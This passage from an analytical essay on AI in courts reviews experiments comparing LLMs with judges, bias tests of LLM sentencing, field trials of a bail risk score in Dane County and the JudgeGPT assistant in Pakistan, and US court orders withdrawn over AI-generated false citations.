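The two models at the bottom also give reason to doubt that LLMs are formalists by nature. GPT-5 may have seen the answers in its training data, since a draft of Klerman and Spamann's paper dates from 2021. But the weaker models could have seen the draft too, and it did not help them much.

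A judge could score near 50% by following a fixed habit rather than guessing. One who always chose the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota version. One who always chose the law that gave the victim more money would also be right half the time. The judges showed signs of both habits. In their own summary, published by Lutzi (2023) in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klerman report that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident anyway. They also report some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. In their 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann wrote that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

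### Did the judges err, or use their discretion?

The war-crimes result might reveal the fallibility of human judges or their "superior wisdom", according to a Washington Post column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

There is good evidence of error in the accident case. Even under the Wyoming rule, which leaves almost no discretion, Spamann and Klerman found decisions less predictable than they had expected. In the published version of the paper, they report at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. The bias towards plaintiffs may also exist outside the laboratory. Klerman examined a database of vehicle-accident cases and found some evidence of it in both federal and state courts, according to an abstract reprinted in TLB's *New Paper on Bias in Choice of Law*.

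Still, 52% probably underestimates how often a working court gets such a question right. Federal judges normally have clerks to research technical points, briefs from lawyers who will quickly point out a mistake, and more than 50 minutes. The experiment compared an LLM with judges who had to work quickly on a question they might not have seen for years.

Posner and Saran partly favour the other reading. In their first paper they wrote that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. In a reply, Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge in Missouri, and the law professor Nancy Rapoport called this one of the study's main points. According to Computertrends, *Silicon Formalism* adds that judges who apply a standard have some freedom, so apparent inconsistency may be a deliberate effort to avoid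 a morally or socially wrong result.

The defence from discretion fits South Dakota much better than Wyoming. The finding on sympathy also counts against it. If the judges were bending the law to reach fairer results, one would expect them to do so more often for the sympathetic party, but Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that they did. The awards of full compensation might be principled, since many people think an injured person should recover everything she lost, but a legislature that caps damages has already considered and rejected that view.

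In the war-crimes case, sympathy for a person did matter, but that differs from having a reason to make an exception. Suppose the landlord's list of deductions reached the tenant on day 34 because the landlord was in intensive care from day 20. A judge with the power to excuse lateness might properly use it, because his excuse bears on the purpose of the deadline. She should not excuse him if he forgot but has a nice manner in court. Spamann and Klöhn varied something closer to the nice manner. Neither experiment included a version in which following the rule would defeat its purpose, so neither tested whether judges depart from rules wisely.

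Posner and Saran had another argument that GPT-4o was the worse judge. It decided much as the students did, and few people think that students are better judges than professionals. Norton and Rapoport wrote that this argument "cracked us up". It isn't very strong, because students could be worse judges overall, for lack of experience with witnesses or settlements, and still be better at applying a precedent.

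The paper's introduction more cautiously suggests that whether the LLM was a better or worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have debated for centuries.

Posner returned to the subject in a public lecture in April 2026, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He attributed the models' formalism to their training on the "official story" of law, meaning the reasons judges publish, which may differ from their actual reasons. He named this gap as one of three obstacles to replacing judges. Another was that human judges belong to a complicated set of institutions and are subject to higher courts and political pressure. He also said that an LLM can't reliably explain its own decisions, because the reasons it gives may have little to do with what produced the answer. But if published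 rulings often hide a judge's real motives, that last objection applies to human judges too.

Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on AI behind the scenes, without always admitting it. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His concern is accountability, which a perfect score on choice of law does not resolve.

He and Saran also doubt that there are many cases in which a judge should apply a rule strictly and emotion would get in the way. This seems too pessimistic. A housing court may see late lists, missed deadlines and unsigned forms every week. A tenant with a foreign name has reason to prefer a judge who applies the 30-day limit to everyone.

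### Sentences close to the average

Criminal sentencing has no table like the one for the accident case. The law usually sets a range, and judges differ widely within it. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study in the University of Haifa's research database, still attempts to measure accuracy. It compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who all sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models received three kinds of prompt: a bare request, a request with examples, and a request to reason step by step.

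The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. This consistency has some value for a defendant, who might otherwise get three years or nine depending on which judge hears the case.

The claim about accuracy is weaker. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the study uses the average of the judges' sentences as a benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The study argues that models that beat this minimal standard are closer to any plausible correct sentence.

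A model can be closer than the judges to their average sentence and still be further from the right one. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 years. Their average is 5, and they are on average 2.4 years away from it. A model that gives 6 years is only one year away, so it scores better than the judges, and a program that output 5 without reading the case file would score perfectly. But if the right sentence was 3 years, the judges were still 2.4 years off on average, while the model was 3 years off.

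Averaging cancels out errors that differ from judge to judge, such as one judge's unusual severity, but not the errors that judges share. If nearly all of them give poor defendants an extra six months, the average includes most of those six months, and a model that matches it will add them too. With only two cases, a model could also land near the average in both and still miss a fact that ought to change the sentence in a third.

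### The same crime with a different defendant

In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues tested 16 models for errors of this kind. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and found where each one gave a particular detail, such as the defendant's sex. They then changed only that detail and asked each model for a prison term. They submitted each version in a separate query, so the model could not compare them.

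They did this for 65 details, which produced 177,100 versions of the facts. Some details concerned the people involved, including their sex, ethnicity, education, wealth and sexual orientation. Others were procedural, such as the level of the court, the age of the judge, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. Hu and colleagues removed crimes for which a detail was legally relevant, as a defendant's job can be in a bribery case.

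Their simplest measure, inconsistency, is the share of cases in which changing the detail changed the prison term. It averaged more than 15% across 15 models set to minimum randomness. The detail probably didn't cause all of these changes, since an LLM can give different answers to identical prompts even at that setting.

Bias means that the changes went in one direction. To measure it, Hu and colleagues fitted this equation for each model and each detail:

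ln(months in prison + 1) = baseline for the case + effect of the changed detail + random error

The baseline accounts for everything else about the case, so the equation compares each defendant only with other versions of himself. The logarithm makes the effect roughly a percentage change, so 0.05 would mean a sentence about 5% longer.

With this many tests, some will look significant by luck. Hu and colleagues tested 96 altered values per model. At a 10% threshold, about ten of these should look significant even if the model ignores every detail. They therefore calculated how likely it was that chance alone would produce at least the number they found, *k*:

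p = Σ (from *l* = *k* to 96) C(96, *l*) × 0.1^*l* × 0.9^(96 − *l*)

By this test, 14 of the 15 models were biased overall. The formula treats the 96 tests as independent, but they use the same pool of judgments, so the exact probabilities may be somewhat inaccurate.

The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, compares the models' sentences with those of the real judges. Suppose the real sentence was 150 months for men and women alike. A model that gives men 100 months and women 200 is biased but equally inaccurate for both, by 50 months. A model that gives men 150 months and women 200 is biased and also less accurate for women. Again, 14 of the 15 models failed.

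Bias was most common for personal traits. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age had one in a single model. A significant effect can be small, changing a sentence by only days. Where the defendant's sex mattered, the models were generally more lenient to women. Where household registration mattered, they tended to give longer sentences to defendants registered as rural than to those registered as urban. Earlier research found both patterns among human judges, and the most obvious explanation is that the models learned them from people.

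Two procedural details, the level of the court and the "compulsory measure" (such as detention before trial), were among those that produced the most bias. Higher courts usually hear more serious crimes, so a model may have learned to associate them with long sentences. But here the crime stayed the same, and a defendant should not serve extra time because a higher court tried him. The judge's characteristics also affected the sentence, which is odd because the model was choosing it.

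Hu and colleagues found that the models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were also more biased. This is a serious problem for the benchmark in the Haifa study, because a model can match judges more closely by copying their prejudices as well as their expertise. None of the models was very close. Their sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so many of the models' sentences must have been far too long.

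Hu and colleagues found that newer and larger models were no fairer, whereas the newest models did best in the accident case. But they used mostly small and mid-sized models without a reasoning step. The one reasoning model they describe, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did not have significantly fewer problems. They did not test whether better prompts would help. The results therefore don't establish how biased the best models of 2026 are, and they cover only one country's criminal law.

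A war criminal's sympathetic portrayal did not change GPT-4o's decisions, while other models gave poor and rich defendants different sentences. The models differ, but the tasks probably contributed to these results too. The appeal and the accident each had two possible answers, and a legal authority supported one of them. A prison term can be any number of months in a wide range, and no rule determines whether it should be 38 or 41, so irrelevant details can affect the answer more easily.

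Other research also suggests that the people in a case can influence an LLM's judgment. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested several models for two human biases. The models showed less of the halo effect than humans do, in which one good quality makes people judge the rest of a person more favourably. They showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, in which people think better of someone's character because that person was wronged. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), LLMs played jurors in controversial criminal cases. Their early impressions persisted, an emotional statement could help or hurt the defendant, and ideology and affinity affected their decisions. The researchers had assigned these jurors personal profiles, so the study is weaker evidence of how a model would behave if a court simply asked it to apply the law.

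If these results carry over to the deposit dispute, an LLM could be quite reliable on whether day 34 is too late and less reliable on how much of the $900 the landlord can keep for a stained carpet. The tenant's name, income or lack of a lawyer might then affect the amount without appearing in the LLM's stated reasons.

A judge reviewing the draft would struggle to catch this because she sees only one file and one figure. An figure of $400 for a carpet looks reasonable even if the model would have produced $250 for a richer tenant. Before buying the system, the court could test for this by changing the names and incomes in a few hundred old files and running them again. Hu and colleagues have published a toolkit for such tests.

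## Two field trials of judges working with AI, in Wisconsin and Pakistan

A court that pairs a judge with an AI system usually hopes the pair will decide better than either would alone. Whether the judge improves on the AI depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI's advice is right, *k* the probability that the judge keeps right advice, and *c* the probability that she corrects wrong advice. The pair can reach the right decision in two ways. Either the advice is right and she keeps it, or the advice is wrong and she corrects it. Adding the two gives:

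accuracy of the pair = *ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose an AI system advises a housing court on whether landlords must return deposits, and its advice is right in 80% of cases. The judge keeps 95% of the right advice and corrects 30% of the wrong advice. Their combined accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82, slightly better than the AI alone. If the judge corrects only 10% of the wrong advice, accuracy falls to 0.78, slightly worse than the AI alone.

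The judge improves on the AI only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. In 100 cases she rejects correct advice four times, so she has to correct more than four of the 20 cases in which the advice was wrong. If the AI were right in 95% of cases and she still rejected 5% of its correct advice, she would introduce nearly five errors in 100 cases and would have to correct more than 95% of the AI's five errors to improve on it. So as the advice improves, human review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone, unless the judge also becomes more selective about when she overrides the AI.

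The pair also has to beat the judge working alone. If she would have got 85% right without advice, the pair's 82% means the advice made her less accurate. We can't work out *k* and *c* from her solo accuracy, because seeing the advice changes how she thinks, and automation bias tends to raise *k* and lower *c* together. Dyevre therefore separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better when they have it. Answering the third question requires a trial in which judges decide some cases with advice and others without it.

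The formula assumes only two possible answers, so that rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. When setting a prison term or a deduction for a stained carpet, a judge can replace one wrong figure with another.

### A risk score at bail hearings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a computer's risk score when choosing a sentence, as long as the score does not determine it. Eric Loomis had objected that the judge who sent him to prison had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program, and that he could not properly challenge the score because the program's maker kept its method secret. The court upheld his sentence but required written warnings about the program's limits. The ruling relies on judges being able to give a score about the right weight after reading a warning.

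A year later, researchers began a trial in the same state to test how judges use a different score at an earlier stage of a criminal case. A person arrested in Dane County, which includes the city of Madison, soon appears before a judicial officer called a commissioner. The commissioner can order cash bail, which the person must deposit to go free, or a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

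The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, turns the person's age and criminal history into scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime. According to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, the PSA does not use race or gender. A second formula combines these scores with local policy and recommends cash bail or a signature bond. The commissioner can ignore the recommendation. Both formulas are much simpler than an LLM.

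*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a randomly chosen half of the hearings got the score, which the prosecution and defence also saw. Kosuke Imai and four colleagues published the first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They believed the trial was the first real-world randomised test of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

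PBS Wisconsin described one of the county's hearings. The arrested man had three pending misdemeanour cases, one involving an assault on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond.

The figures suggest that the score often worked like this, as a nudge. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of the trial. The counts they published give these rates of cash bail:

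| | Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner did not see the PSA | 89 of 599 (15%) | 149 of 344 (43%) |
| Commissioner saw the PSA | 70 of 613 (11%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it, compared with about 70% when they didn't. Even when they saw it, they rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. The share of people who got cash bail rose only from 25.2% to 25.6%, so the score seems to have affected who got cash bail more than how many people did.

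### Were the commissioners' decisions any better?

Agreeing with advice more often is an improvement only if the advice is good. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat cash bail as unnecessary if the person would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. They treat a signature bond as a mistake if the person committed a new crime, which in practice means an arrest for one. Unnecessary cash bail is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

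Random assignment gets round part of this problem. Because chance divided the cases, about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose it is 75 in every 100. If commissioners without the score give signature bonds to 60 of them, the other 15 get unnecessary cash bail. If commissioners with the score give signature bonds to 62, only 13 do. The difference is two, and it would still be two if the unknown 75 were really 80. Therefore:

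change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in signature bonds that went well)

The researchers can count the signature bonds that went well, so they can calculate the change in unnecessary bail without knowing its original level.

This method assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. That assumption may not fully hold when a commissioner announces the score in court, as in the hearing above, because someone who hears that a formula favoured their release might behave differently. The effect is probably small.

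Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score made no significant difference to unnecessary cash bail, to signature bonds followed by new crimes, or to the two kinds of error combined. Because judges had only two options, every decision that the score changed either corrected an error or introduced one. If the total number of errors stayed about the same, the score must have introduced roughly as many errors as it corrected.

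They also compared the commissioners' decisions with following the score alone. No hearing was decided that way, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. The range was narrow enough to show that following the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners imposed, without clearly preventing more crime.

Whether the score alone did worse than the commissioners depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. The commissioners did better if unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. At lower weights the comparison was inconclusive, and the score did not do better at any weight between 0.01 and 100. According to the paper's abstract, replacing the judge gives worse performance, which is slightly too strong if both mistakes are equally bad. The evidence against the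 score was stronger for violent crime. The longer preprint, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), reports a threshold of 0.35, so the commissioners did better even if unnecessary bail counts as much less bad than a signature bond followed by a violent crime.

The same researchers gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open LLM that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It would also have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioners did, in every group of arrestees. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it was given only a dozen facts about each person and nothing from a hearing. A newer model might do better, but the improvement would be limited because those facts don't predict much.

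### Results by race

For non-white arrestees, who made up 47% of the cases, relying on the score alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail and significantly more errors overall than the commissioners' decisions did. For white arrestees, the difference was not statistically significant.

A formula that ignores race can still treat groups differently if its inputs differ between them. The Government Performance Lab's *Advancing Pretrial Justice* reports that Black residents made up 5% of the county's population but 44% of referrals to its pretrial services between 2018 and 2020. It also reports that Black and Native American residents faced disproportionately high arrest rates and risk assessments.

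So the commissioners' freedom to reject the score probably spared some non-white arrestees unnecessary bail. In the bail research that Peluso Lopes cites, by contrast, judges' overrides were harsher on Black defendants. Discretion can evidently help or harm non-white defendants, and a court would have to check its own records to find out which. Giving commissioners the score while leaving the decision to them did not significantly change their accuracy for white or non-white arrestees.

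### Why the score changed so little

The full trial had similar results. Danser and colleagues found a modest shift in decisions towards the score's recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45% when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. But 28% of all the people in hearings with the score committed a new offence, compared with 27% in hearings without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

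Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the score did not rank people very well, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even a perfect score would have prevented few crimes. An assistant did help in the default-judgment experiment described earlier, where the answers were in the case file.

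Judges may still need help. Courthouse News reports on research by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct before trial. A better tool might correct those mistakes, but judges might also ignore it.

In a 2019 memo called *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the Dane County official Colleen Clark-Bernhardt announced that the county would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The county did this without waiting for the trial's final report, which came four years later.

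### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for Pakistani trial judges, can help with research, summaries, translation and drafting, whereas a bail score gives a judge one recommendation. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) developed JudgeGPT with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, they tested it on 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary.

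Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. The average judge in the trial was deciding 115 cases a month, or more than five every working day.

JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 court opinions and statutes by keyword, gives the model the ten best-matching passages, and adds footnotes that let the judge open the passages used for an answer. It has hidden instructions to cite only cases it has been given.

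Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned the judges to three groups. The first, which included most of the judges, got the tool and a course on using it, with six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks and practical assignments. The course taught them to look out for invented citations and to check answers against the sources. The second group got the tool and a general course on technology and law. The third got only the general course.

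| | Tool and specific training | Tool and general course | General course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Extra logins per judge | 56 | 10 | Comparison group |
| Extra prompts per judge | 212 | 25 | Comparison group |
| Say they often use generative AI | 13 points more | 6 points more (not significant) | 55% |

As the last row shows, more than half of the judges in the third group who answered the follow-up survey said they often used AI, presumably through other products. The trial therefore measures the effect of JudgeGPT on judges who could already use a public chatbot.

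The arms also did not all start together. The trial's registry document, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), describes a first draw in February 2024 that assigned 488 judges to receive the tool and training at once and 492 others to wait until later that year. The second and third groups in the table took their courses in early 2025.

### More cases, and a surprisingly large effect

Pakistan's official statistics count resolved cases by district and not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated what share of each district's judges had received the tool and training in the first wave. They then compared changes in 2024 across 118 districts, using an equation of this form:

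cases resolved = district's usual level + effect of the year + β × share of judges trained + controls + error

The share of trained judges is set to zero before 2024. The estimate of β is 9,239. About 20% of judges were trained in the median district, which implies 0.2 × 9,239, or 1,848, extra resolved cases a year. This is a 6.3% gain over the 29,201 cases that the average district resolved.

A 6.3% increase in cases resolved across a whole district implies a much larger increase for each trained judge. If only a fifth of the judges had the tool, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases, assuming they had average caseloads and their colleagues' output did not change. Yet by week 40 the average trained judge had logged in fewer than 60 times and sent a little over 200 prompts, or about five a week, while deciding around 27 cases a week. Five prompts could save hours if each produced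 a long draft, but a gain of nearly a third would still be remarkable.

Another possibility is that some districts were already improving faster. The draw determined which volunteers got the tool first, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. A district with many judges who are keen on new technology may also have been about to speed up for other reasons. Mehmood and colleagues have evidence against this, since the districts had similar characteristics at the start and their trends differed little before 2024. The waiting group got access in autumn 2024, which also makes the comparison less clear. JudgeGPT probably helped judges resolve more cases, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

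They estimate that each dollar spent on the tool saved the courts a net $38.50, based on the cost of employing enough judges to resolve the extra cases. If they overestimated the number of extra cases, this figure is also too high. Trained judges did not report longer hours or a heavier workload, so the gain probably did not come from extra effort.

### Did quality suffer?

Mehmood and colleagues checked whether faster decisions led to more appeals. On average, there were about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. A 20-percentage-point increase in the share of trained judges was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 cases, a drop of less than 1%, which is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. So there is no sign that the extra decisions led to more appeals, but it will take years to find out how many of those decisions higher courts reverse.

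They also collected about 4,000 written opinions that judges submitted as coursework. An OpenAI model compared opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It picked the later opinion as the better one in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges who used the tool, and in 42% for the control group. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers checked a sample without knowing which opinion was which. Their combined view matched the model's choice 71% of the time, and they agreed with each other 73% of the time.

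This is fairly weak evidence of better rulings. The estimate covers 259 judges, and a more demanding statistical test could not rule out that the tool had no effect. Judges may have submitted their best work. An OpenAI model may also rate text more highly when another OpenAI model helped write it, though the agreement with the lawyers makes this somewhat less of a concern. A model that reads only the opinion can assess whether the reasoning is clear, but not whether the judge got the facts right.

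Mehmood and colleagues found no significant change in bias against women or in favour of Islam in the language of the opinions. This does not rule out bias in the decisions themselves, such as the effects of a defendant's wealth and sex found in the Chinese sentencing tests.

### Catching the machine's mistakes

Neither trial measured automation bias directly, which would require knowing when the advice was wrong and whether the judge accepted it anyway. The Dane County results come closer to measuring it. The commissioners rejected many of the score's recommendations for cash bail, so they did not defer to it wholesale. But the score led some of them to make worse decisions, since it changed decisions without reducing errors.

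Commissioners were better than the score alone at avoiding unnecessary cash bail, so rejecting some of its recommendations was better than accepting them all. Yet when Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the score recommended cash bail and cases where it did not, they found no significant evidence that seeing the score had helped. The most likely explanation is that the commissioners' useful judgment came from the hearing and the file, and that they would have used it without the score.

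In the chat logs from Pakistan, judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask JudgeGPT for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the outcome and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, judges asked JudgeGPT to do work close to the core of judging, such as assessing which decision was right, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little input. The judges sent about 270,000 prompts, so this last group would contain more than 50,000. Colombia's Constitutional Court would forbid many of those requests.

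The logs do not show whether a judge who asked for a full order checked every line of it or signed it unread. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to adopt a "trust-but-verify" approach and warned them about automation bias, according to the news site Nukta. The court cited a study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of legal outputs. JudgeGPT's searchable sources should make hallucinations less common, but a judge has to open its footnotes to benefit from them.

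Judges who took the specific course used the tool more for improving text and summarising, and less for open legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. A judge can easily tell if an edit has changed what she meant to write, but to check an answer to "what is the law on late notices?" she has to know the law or look it up. The course therefore led judges to request less risky advice, which is valuable even if it did not make them better at spotting errors.

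Judges who received access to JudgeGPT without specific training became just as supportive of using AI in their work as those who were trained, although they used the tool far less. A court that gives judges accounts and then asks whether they like the tool could easily get encouraging answers from judges who have not learned to check it.

But the trial does not show that judges need training to resolve more cases, or that training makes them better at oversight. The district records end in 2024, before the group with only the general course got the tool, so they include no results for untrained users. Mehmood and colleagues also did not measure how often trained and untrained judges corrected wrong answers, which is *c* in the formula. The Dane County trial did not test training either, because it varied only whether commissioners saw the score. A direct test would give trained and untrained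 judges mock files with drafts, some sound and some containing an invented case or a misread statute. Counting which drafts they accepted and rejected would measure both *k* and *c*.

### Which parties gained or lost

The Dane County researchers broke down their results by race and sex and counted days in jail. In their main results, they did not separate arrestees by income, though $300 bail might inconvenience one person and keep another in jail for weeks. They also did not compare arrestees who had good lawyers with those who had bad ones, even though both sides' lawyers had the score and could use it in argument.

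The Pakistani results contain even less information about the parties. The main analysis counts cases and appeals but does not report whether claimants or defendants won more often, or whether people without lawyers did worse. If judges in the tenant's housing court started using JudgeGPT and resolved 6% more cases, she might get her $900 in March instead of September. Or the judges might be dismissing more claims from people who filled in the wrong form, which takes little time and also counts as resolving a case. The appeal rate might stay the same either way, because many tenants would not appeal a bad ruling, though the landlord with 4,000 flats probably would.

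Researchers could check some of this by using the 4,000 opinions that Mehmood and colleagues already have to record, where the text allows, who won, how much they received and whether they had a lawyer.

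## American court orders issued with AI errors

Neither trial could show what happens when a court issues an unchecked draft, but three American orders provide examples. On 30 June 2025, a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in a divorce case because the order relied on two cases that do not exist. On 23 July, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi each withdrew an order that contained false material. Staff of both judges had used AI. AI was probably also the source of the fake cases in the Georgia order, but the appeals court made no finding about this.

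### An intern's research in New Jersey

The drug company CorMedix asked Judge Julien Neals to dismiss a securities lawsuit against it. His opinion appeared on the public docket, the court's record of the case, on 30 June 2025. Neals (2025) later explained in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research without permission or disclosure. Neals already prohibited generative AI for research and drafting, but he had only told his staff orally. The intern's law school also prohibited it.

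Drafts in Judge Neals's chambers (his office and staff) normally go through several reviews, including cite-checking software. Neals said this draft reached the docket without those reviews.

CorMedix's lawyers found the errors and wrote to Neals on 22 July. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, summarised their complaints in a letter asking Neals for an explanation. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to court decisions that did not contain them. It described motions to dismiss in earlier cases as denied when judges had granted them, which made CorMedix's own motion look weaker.

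Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. On 19 August he issued a new opinion denying the motion to dismiss. Grassley objected that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals replied that a footnote on page 10 did. The footnote says the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but it does not mention ChatGPT or the false quotations.

### A clerk's draft in Mississippi

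News From The States reported that on 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily stopped Mississippi from enforcing a law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) says that one of his law clerks used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket.

The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute and made claims the record did not support, according to MeriTalk. It also referred to declarations (written statements made as evidence) by four people who had nothing to do with the case.

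This draft also reached the docket without the usual review. The defendants asked Wingate to correct it, the plaintiffs did not object, and he replaced it on 23 July. In an order of 1 August he called the mistakes "clerical". He later explained that he meant a failure to confirm certain information, not a flaw in the core legal reasoning or the result. But the mistakes included misquoting a statute, which is hard to call clerical in an order that suspends a statute.

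Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and his staff to print and attach every cited case. Printing would expose an invented case, but MeriTalk lists none among the errors. To catch the errors it does list, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the statute and the case file.

Both judges used the same words to describe their orders, calling each "a draft that should have never been docketed". Neither explained how the draft came to be docketed or whether he had read it first, although Grassley had asked Neals to describe the human review. If nobody reviewed the drafts, these incidents are weak evidence about automation bias, because no judge had a chance to be misled. They would be much more worrying if someone had reviewed the drafts and missed the declarations from four people who had no part in the case.

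### A lawyer's order in Georgia

In the Georgia case, the false citations came from outside the court. Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, set out the history for the state's Court of Appeals. A husband filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife "by publication", meaning through a public notice instead of papers delivered to her. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 the wife asked it to reopen the case, saying she had moved to Texas and he had not made a reasonable effort to find her. After a hearing, the trial judge refused.

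American judges often ask the winning side's lawyer to draft the order, and the husband's lawyer appears to have drafted this one. It relied on two fictitious cases, which the lawyer had cited in her response to the wife's request, along with five others that do not seem to exist. The trial judge or a clerk could have found the problem by looking up any of the seven.

The wife pointed out the two fictitious cases when she appealed. The husband's lawyer did not respond to this, and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were bad. Seven of the cases did not exist, and four were real but irrelevant. The lawyer cited one of the fictitious cases to support a request for attorney's fees.

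The appeals court suspected AI but said it could not determine "who (or what)" had put the cases in the order. It noted that a 73% rate of bad citations is consistent with a general-purpose LLM, because researchers had found that several older models hallucinated at least 75% of the time. That comparison is weak, since the researchers had asked the models about courts' core rulings, not for citations to put in a brief. The better evidence of AI use is that a lawyer writing without it would rarely invent so many cases.

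Wingate's rule about printing cases would have stopped this order if the trial court had applied it to lawyers' drafts, because nobody can print a nonexistent case. A ban on AI in chambers, like the one Neals has now put in writing, would not have stopped the order.

### Who is left to notice

A false statement in a draft ruling should have to get past a clerk, a judge and the losing party. In the two federal cases, the judge's own staff introduced the errors. In the Georgia case, the judge trusted a lawyer who had an interest in the result. The opposing party was the only check left, and found the errors in all three cases.

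The federal defendants were well placed to spot the errors. CorMedix could tell whether its own people had made the statements in the opinion, and Mississippi's lawyers could check who had given evidence. We know about these orders only because somebody noticed the errors. Similar errors in orders against people who could not check them would be much less likely to be found, so we can infer very little from three examples about how common the problem is.

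Suppose the landlord's lawyer drafts the order in the deposit case. The order says that posting a list counts as delivering it, and cites an invented appellate decision. The tenant would notice if the order misquoted her, but she has no reason to doubt the citation. If she searches for the case on a free website and finds nothing, she may assume the website is incomplete.

A party who discovers an error must still get it corrected. The Georgia wife needed the appeals court's permission to appeal. Under the court's rules, the person appealing is also supposed to pay for a transcript of the hearing, and she had not supplied one. Without a transcript, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law and will not review findings about the evidence. The court set this presumption aside because the fictitious cases were visible in the order itself. If the order had instead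 contained invented testimony from the hearing, she would probably have needed the transcript to prove it was invented.

Neals and Wingate both said they removed their orders from public view partly to keep people without lawyers from relying on them in later cases. That is sensible, but an unrepresented person is in more danger when she herself loses because of such an order.

### Correction, appeal and discipline

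Asking the judge to correct the order is the quickest remedy. Neals withdrew his order a day after receiving the letter, and Wingate's stood for three days. But a judge can correct a ruling without revealing how the errors arose. Neals and Wingate did not fully explain the errors until October, after Grassley had written to them. The judge in Cartagena, by contrast, had printed his whole exchange with ChatGPT in the ruling.

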